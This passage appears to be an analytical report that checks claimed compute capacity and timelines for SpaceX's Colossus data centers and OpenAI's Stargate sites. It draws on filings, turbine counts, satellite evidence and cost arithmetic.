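It is unclear which dates SpaceX used to measure how quickly it built the clusters. It wrote that it brought the 210 MW cluster online in 91 days, but more than seven months passed between the warehouse purchase and October 19, when Epoch AI believes the cluster was running. The company may have started counting in July, when a post by Musk showed racks already installed. SpaceX also wrote that the 220 MW cluster followed in 64 days. If those days began on October 19, the cluster was online by late December and the January figure should be 490 MW.

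The power supply makes it unlikely that Colossus 2 was running 490 MW of IT equipment, which would take nearly 690 MW at the default ratio. The site had no grid connection and depended on gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the turbines' capacity at about 495 MW in February.

SpaceX's later disclosures also contradict the January claim. The company reports "nameplate" capacity, the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one draws. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the company-wide figure as 0.6 gigawatts at the end of September 2025, and the filing gives 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026. Colossus 1 accounted for about a third of a gigawatt, so Colossus 2 could not have had a full gigawatt even in March. The closest figure to a gigawatt in January was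 the combined power supply of the two sites, roughly 500 MW at each. Musk may have meant that total, although his claim was about one cluster.

By June 30, SpaceX's nameplate total was 1.4 gigawatts, which leaves a little over 1 gigawatt for Colossus 2 if the company had few chips outside Colossus 1 and 2. Musk's figure was therefore about five months early, and Epoch AI's forecast was off by about a month.

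It is less clear that a gigawatt at Colossus 2 has ever worked as one training cluster. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model there in May 2026, but Anthropic was due to start using part of Colossus 2 in June, just as the site approached a gigawatt.

### What the filing's 1.0 gigawatt includes

SpaceX wrote in the filing that Colossus 1 and 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". The clusters it described as already online add up to much less:

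130 + 210 + 220 = 560 MW

The itemized list leaves out the later chips at Colossus 1, which are another 100,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200-type GPUs. They would add about 180 MW of server power, for a total of 740 MW. The remaining 260 MW most likely comes from the next expansion at Colossus 2, which SpaceX described in the same filing as not yet fully operational.

If SpaceX's 1.0 GW total includes networking and storage, the gap shrinks to 170 MW, because Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at the two sites add up to 830 MW in early April. Either way, the total seems to include many chips that were installed but not yet in service. SpaceX's definition allows this because it covers installed capacity and excludes actual power use. The total is therefore probably higher than the sites' operational capacity, though it may be accurate as SpaceX defines it.

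### The disputed turbines

Since Colossus 2 ran on gas turbines, counting them should show how much computing it could support. But the counts at Southaven differ widely:

| Date | Turbines | Who gave the count |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 27 | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | 33 | Groups suing xAI |
| After the lawsuit | 46 | Mississippi's environmental regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
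| July 2026 | 69 | SemiAnalysis |

Some of the spread arose because xAI kept installing turbines throughout the period. But the groups that sued in April, including the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had apparently missed about a dozen.

Permits would have been a poor guide to the turbines on site. Mississippi treats trailer-mounted turbines as temporary and exempts them from permits for up to a year. In March 2026 it issued a permit for 41 permanent generators with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, but as of Cleanview's review xAI had installed none of them, and the turbines in the table were all separate from these 41. At Colossus 1, the original permit covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35.

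xAI had reason to show regulators less power than its public claims implied. A gigawatt of computing with no grid connection needs well over a gigawatt of generation, and every turbine adds to the pollution that residents and regulators object to. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines*, cited an estimate that about half of the unpermitted turbines would emit 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. None of this shows that xAI gave regulators a false count. The regulator's figure was higher than the one its opponents had used.

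Arguing in court against an emergency shutdown, xAI said its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. That supports using the turbines' capacity as a ceiling on the site's computing. Cleanview estimated that capacity at 1.3 gigawatts in May, enough for about 930 MW of IT power at the default ratio, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for June. Counting turbines alone would be misleading because the models vary in size. SemiAnalysis put the capacity of the 69 turbines it saw in July at "more than 1.2 gigawatts", which is not clearly higher than Cleanview's estimate for 59 turbines.

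Turbines may soon matter less. On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, and that this would add "almost a gigawatt" (Faisal, 2026, in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). Two days later a local outlet ran the headline *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (The Nashville Focal, 2026), but Musk had described a connection still in progress.

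### The targets for 2027

SpaceX plans to grow far beyond Memphis. In August 2026 Musk predicted up to 10 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). In October he raised the target and told investors he would be "surprised" by less than 13 gigawatts. The company had 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

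That was only 0.3 gigawatts more than three months earlier. If SpaceX reaches 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, it will have to add an average of 2.5 gigawatts a quarter to reach 13 a year later. On the October earnings call, the company described bringing about 200,000 GB300s online each month. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that this pace adds between 0.28 and 0.44 gigawatts a month, or at most about 5 gigawatts a year. They estimate that reaching the target would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone, whereas SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter was $19.6 billion.

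SemiAnalysis argues that the plan is feasible. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pointed to SpaceX's record of fast construction, the supply of gas generation equipment and the high prices AI companies will pay for capacity within months. They expected customers' payments and financing from Nvidia to cover much of the cost. By November, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, could see 3.6 gigawatts under construction and had identified more than 9 gigawatts of data center capacity and more than 8 gigawatts of power.

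The construction is the strongest part of this case because other analysts can check it in satellite images. SemiAnalysis slightly overstates xAI's record of speed. Its August article says that xAI built 300 MW at Colossus 1 in 122 days, but according to SpaceX's filing, the 122 days cover only the first 130 MW. Even if all 9 GW were in addition to the existing 1.7 GW, the total would be about 11 GW, so a 13 GW target would depend on sites that SemiAnalysis had not yet identified.

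The finance chief's projection of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 can be tested sooner. To reach the low end, SpaceX has to add 0.8 gigawatts in one quarter, more than twice what it added in the previous quarter.

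## Checking a building plan: Stargate

A building plan proves true or false only after a company announces it. An outsider can check it by splitting it into sites, finding out what stage each site has reached and comparing that progress with the dates the company promised. For Stargate, this first requires establishing what OpenAI promised, because it reworded the promise several times.

### What OpenAI promised

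OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025) described a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US infrastructure for OpenAI. The Japanese investment company SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and the investment firm MGX were the other initial investors. The announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, but one came later.

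| Date | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to start "immediately" |
| July 2025 | $500 billion for 10 GW over four years; over 5 GW under development |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW planned and over $400 billion in three years; on course to secure all 10 GW by the end of 2025 |
| April 2026 | 10 GW already secured, against a target date of 2029 |

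OpenAI's September statement with Oracle and SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025) set a date that outsiders could check, and the company almost certainly missed it. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Unless its total was far above 10 GW by then, it had only about 7 GW at the end of January. In that April post, OpenAI measured its progress only against 2029, so it could call itself "ahead of schedule". Particle.news' *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On*, a summary of press reports, gives about 7.5 GW for 2025.

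The wording of the goal also changed, from "invest" to "secure". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), the 10 GW consists of signed contracts, and Stargate has become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data center plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 GW of the latest 3 GW came from Amazon, which was not an original partner. OpenAI can therefore meet its target partly by renting capacity that another company would have built anyway.

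### Who pays

Soon after the January announcement, Musk posted that Stargate's main investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, in Abilene, Texas.

A visit would not have settled the matter, because Stargate was not paying for that site. The data center developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl had begun financing it in October 2024, three months before the announcement. A May 2025 press report quoted by Siegler said the Stargate company had still not invested there. Crusoe and Blue Owl had put in about $5 billion in cash, and JPMorgan had lent $9.6 billion. Oracle leases the buildings and, according to TechSpot, committed about $40 billion for the chips. OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle.

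Later reports mostly support Musk's doubts about the announced investors. Mascarenhas and Efrati's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* reported commitments that add up to $38 billion, well short of the $100 billion that Stargate was to start investing immediately. In June 2025, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said on an earnings call that Stargate had not formed yet, according to Asianet Newsable. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not finalized any new data center deals (Gil, in *OpenAI and Softbank's $500 Billion Data Center Project Is Already Stumbling*). By February 2026, Stargate still had no staff and was developing no data centers, according to a report in The Information summarized in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*.

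OpenAI also tried to build its own data centers, but lenders questioned whether it could repay them, according to Financial News (2026). It then made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank, which own the sites while OpenAI controls the design. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* put OpenAI's payments to Oracle under one such deal at more than $30 billion a year, starting within three years.

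Musk's figure for SoftBank remains unconfirmed. He seems to have been right that the venture did not have its money in hand, but that was a poor guide to whether the data centers would be built, because other companies and their lenders paid for them.

### Abilene: from chips to gigawatts

Abilene is the only Stargate site with chips running, and its eight buildings are nearly identical, which makes the arithmetic easy. Each holds about 50,000 GB200-type GPUs. At 2,090 watts of IT power and 2.53 H100e per GPU:

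50,000 × 2,090 watts = about 104 MW of IT power

50,000 × 2.53 = about 127,000 H100e

Crusoe reported 103 MW per building. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (2025) describes the two-building first phase as a 206 MW development, so the lender was using the same figure. Eight buildings at 103 MW come to 824 MW of IT power, enough for about 1.0 million H100e.

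heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives a total of 800,000 GPUs because it treats the planned 400,000 GB200s as boards with two GPUs each. That total is too high, since 800,000 GPUs would need about 1.7 GW of IT power and the whole facility is designed for 1.2 GW. Oracle's reported $40 billion for the chips would be $100,000 for each of 400,000 GPUs, nearly twice the per-GPU cost of servers and networking in Epoch AI's cost model. The reported sum may cover more than the chips in these eight buildings.

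Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW across eight buildings. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from its chip model or the cooling model it also used for Colossus. Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building as the most trustworthy and consistent value, though it is well below the middle of the range. This is close to what the developer's figures imply, since Crusoe's 103 MW of IT power becomes 144 MW at the default ratio of 1.4, and an eighth of the advertised 1.2 GW is 150 MW.

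### Abilene: when the buildings started running

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the buildings as follows:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image, Crusoe's announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Oracle's April statement plus a month |
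| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Pace of the earlier buildings |

In September 2025 OpenAI called Abilene "up and running", and Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase was live. Epoch AI counted only one building. The satellite image showed cars in neat rows beside Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment still around Building 2. Cleanview, which tracks data centers' power supply, counts the whole 200 MW phase as energized that month. Both counts can be right, since a building can have power before all its chips are working.

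The first two buildings certainly work. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene.

That month Epoch AI also made its largest known error about the site. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), its survey of the US sites published on April 17, put Abilene at 0.6 GW because Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Oracle's figure was evidently IT power, while Epoch AI's was facility power. Oracle's 200 MW is equivalent to about 0.3 GW of facility power, so the estimate was twice the true value. Epoch AI corrected it within a day or so and, according to its *Changelog*, also moved its date for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

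In the March image, fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two buildings that were running, which was a clue that 3 and 4 were not. Even their corrected date may be too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release as showing that they were still not online in June.

The September figure is much firmer because it describes capacity already delivered. On an earnings call, Clay Magouyrk, by then Oracle's chief executive, told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been "delivered to the customer". That is exactly 103 MW per building. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, which is reasonable because Oracle supplies the chips and not the buildings.

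Nobody has confirmed that the last two buildings are running. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. It assumed that Building 3 started running seven months after that image, in April, and so estimated that Building 8 would start in October. But Epoch AI's timeline now has Building 3 starting in late May, so the same reasoning puts Building 8 in late November, or later if Cleanview is right. All eight buildings may be running by now, but 618 MW is the safer figure.

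### Delay, cost and the dropped expansion

In May 2025, two buildings were scheduled to come online that year and the other six in mid-2026 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI's biggest data centre*). The first two came online on time. Four more were ready by September 2026, and the last two are at least four months late if "mid-2026" meant the end of June.

Cleanview blames the strategy of building power plants on site. It found that Crusoe built the first two buildings in about 12 months, faster than any other project it had measured, but that the next two missed the March 2026 date in their building permits. It also cites The Information's report that equipment problems took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, begun around the same time as Abilene, used grid power and passed 1 GW in March 2026. The gap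 has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Indiana site at 1,037 MW of IT power in November and Abilene at 824 MW.

Cleanview compares a cost of $19.2 billion per gigawatt, which Crusoe's chief executive gave and which includes the gas plants, with $9–11 billion per gigawatt for a typical building without chips. The real difference may be smaller, because the two figures may count power differently. Crusoe and its partners raised roughly $15 billion for Abilene, which is $18 billion per gigawatt of IT power or $12.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so the chief executive was probably counting IT power. If the typical figure counts facility power, much of the difference disappears. A site on the grid also pays for its power plants eventually, through its electricity bills.

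Cleanview's article contains no response from OpenAI or Crusoe. OpenAI had said two months earlier that it was ahead of schedule, but it was referring to contracts, so its statement does not rebut a complaint about construction.

OpenAI has also given up part of its original plan for Abilene. In September 2025 it listed a possible 600 MW expansion nearby, and at one point it planned to bring the site to 2.1 GW. In March 2026 it dropped the expansion, and Epoch AI reports that it decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site, which Crusoe is also developing. Estimates of Stargate's size from satellite images now have to exclude Microsoft's buildings.

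### The other six sites

In its April 2026 survey, Epoch AI projected that the seven US sites would together have over 9 GW of facility power. Only Abilene was running at the time.

| Site | Projected facility power | State in April 2026 | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roof going onto first building | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
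| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roof on first building | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared | Unknown |

Shackelford is the furthest along of the large Stargate sites. Its developer, Vantage, promised the first building for late 2026, but a state filing lists February 2027 as the completion date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to install and test the equipment, and projects that the first building will start running in August 2027 and all ten by November 2028. The power supply became more certain in November 2026, when Texas approved 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). An earlier permit, for 709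 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs.

The New Mexico site, known as Project Jupiter, has the most obvious obstacles. Its fuel cells need natural gas, and in March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied it. In September, amid protests and court disputes, Oracle promised the state 2 GW of renewable energy, although the data center would still run on gas (Darth Sahara (2026), in *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated that month, still projects 5.1 million H100e in late 2028, up from its April projection of 4.6 million.

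OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that Milam and Lordstown could together grow to 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. Milam is under construction, and filings indicated that its first building would be ready by October 2026, but Epoch AI does not expect the full 1.2 GW there until late 2028. At Lordstown, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data center construction in April. The site is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, and the town has since banned future data centers. Lordstown looks very unlikely to have a working data center by the end of December.

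Port Washington and Saline Township had only begun construction that winter, and residents are still fighting the Michigan project.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has announced larger sites. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported plans for 3.2 GW in Georgia. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio, separate from Lordstown, with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and has reportedly agreed to cover the owner's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. The guarantee suggests that doubts about OpenAI's credit remain.

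The dollar figures for these sites are nearly useless for comparing their size. The $30 billion for the Georgia site is about $9 billion per gigawatt, so it probably excludes the chips, while the reported $165 billion for Project Jupiter is about $75 billion per gigawatt.

### How much of the 10 gigawatts is running

OpenAI has not specified whether its 10 GW is IT power or facility power, and Epoch AI notes that the figures for individual sites mix the two. The share therefore has to be worked out both ways:

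| Abilene buildings counted | If the 10 GW is facility power | If the 10 GW is IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Six, delivered by Oracle's account | 0.88 GW, or 9% | 0.62 GW, or 6% |
| Eight, by Epoch AI's estimate | 1.18 GW, or 12% | 0.82 GW, or 8% |

These shares cover only the Stargate sites. The share of the contracted 10 GW in operation could be higher, because OpenAI's contracts also include capacity at Amazon and the cloud company CoreWeave, some of which may already be running. That share can't be calculated from OpenAI's company-wide total, because the total includes chips the company was renting before Stargate existed.

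The deadline, four years after the original announcement, is January 2029. In Epoch AI's April survey, five sites were due to finish in the last quarter of 2028, so a delay like the one at Abilene would push them past the deadline. The Ohio campus could make up only a little of the shortfall, since its first 800 MW is due in 2028 and construction will continue until 2032.
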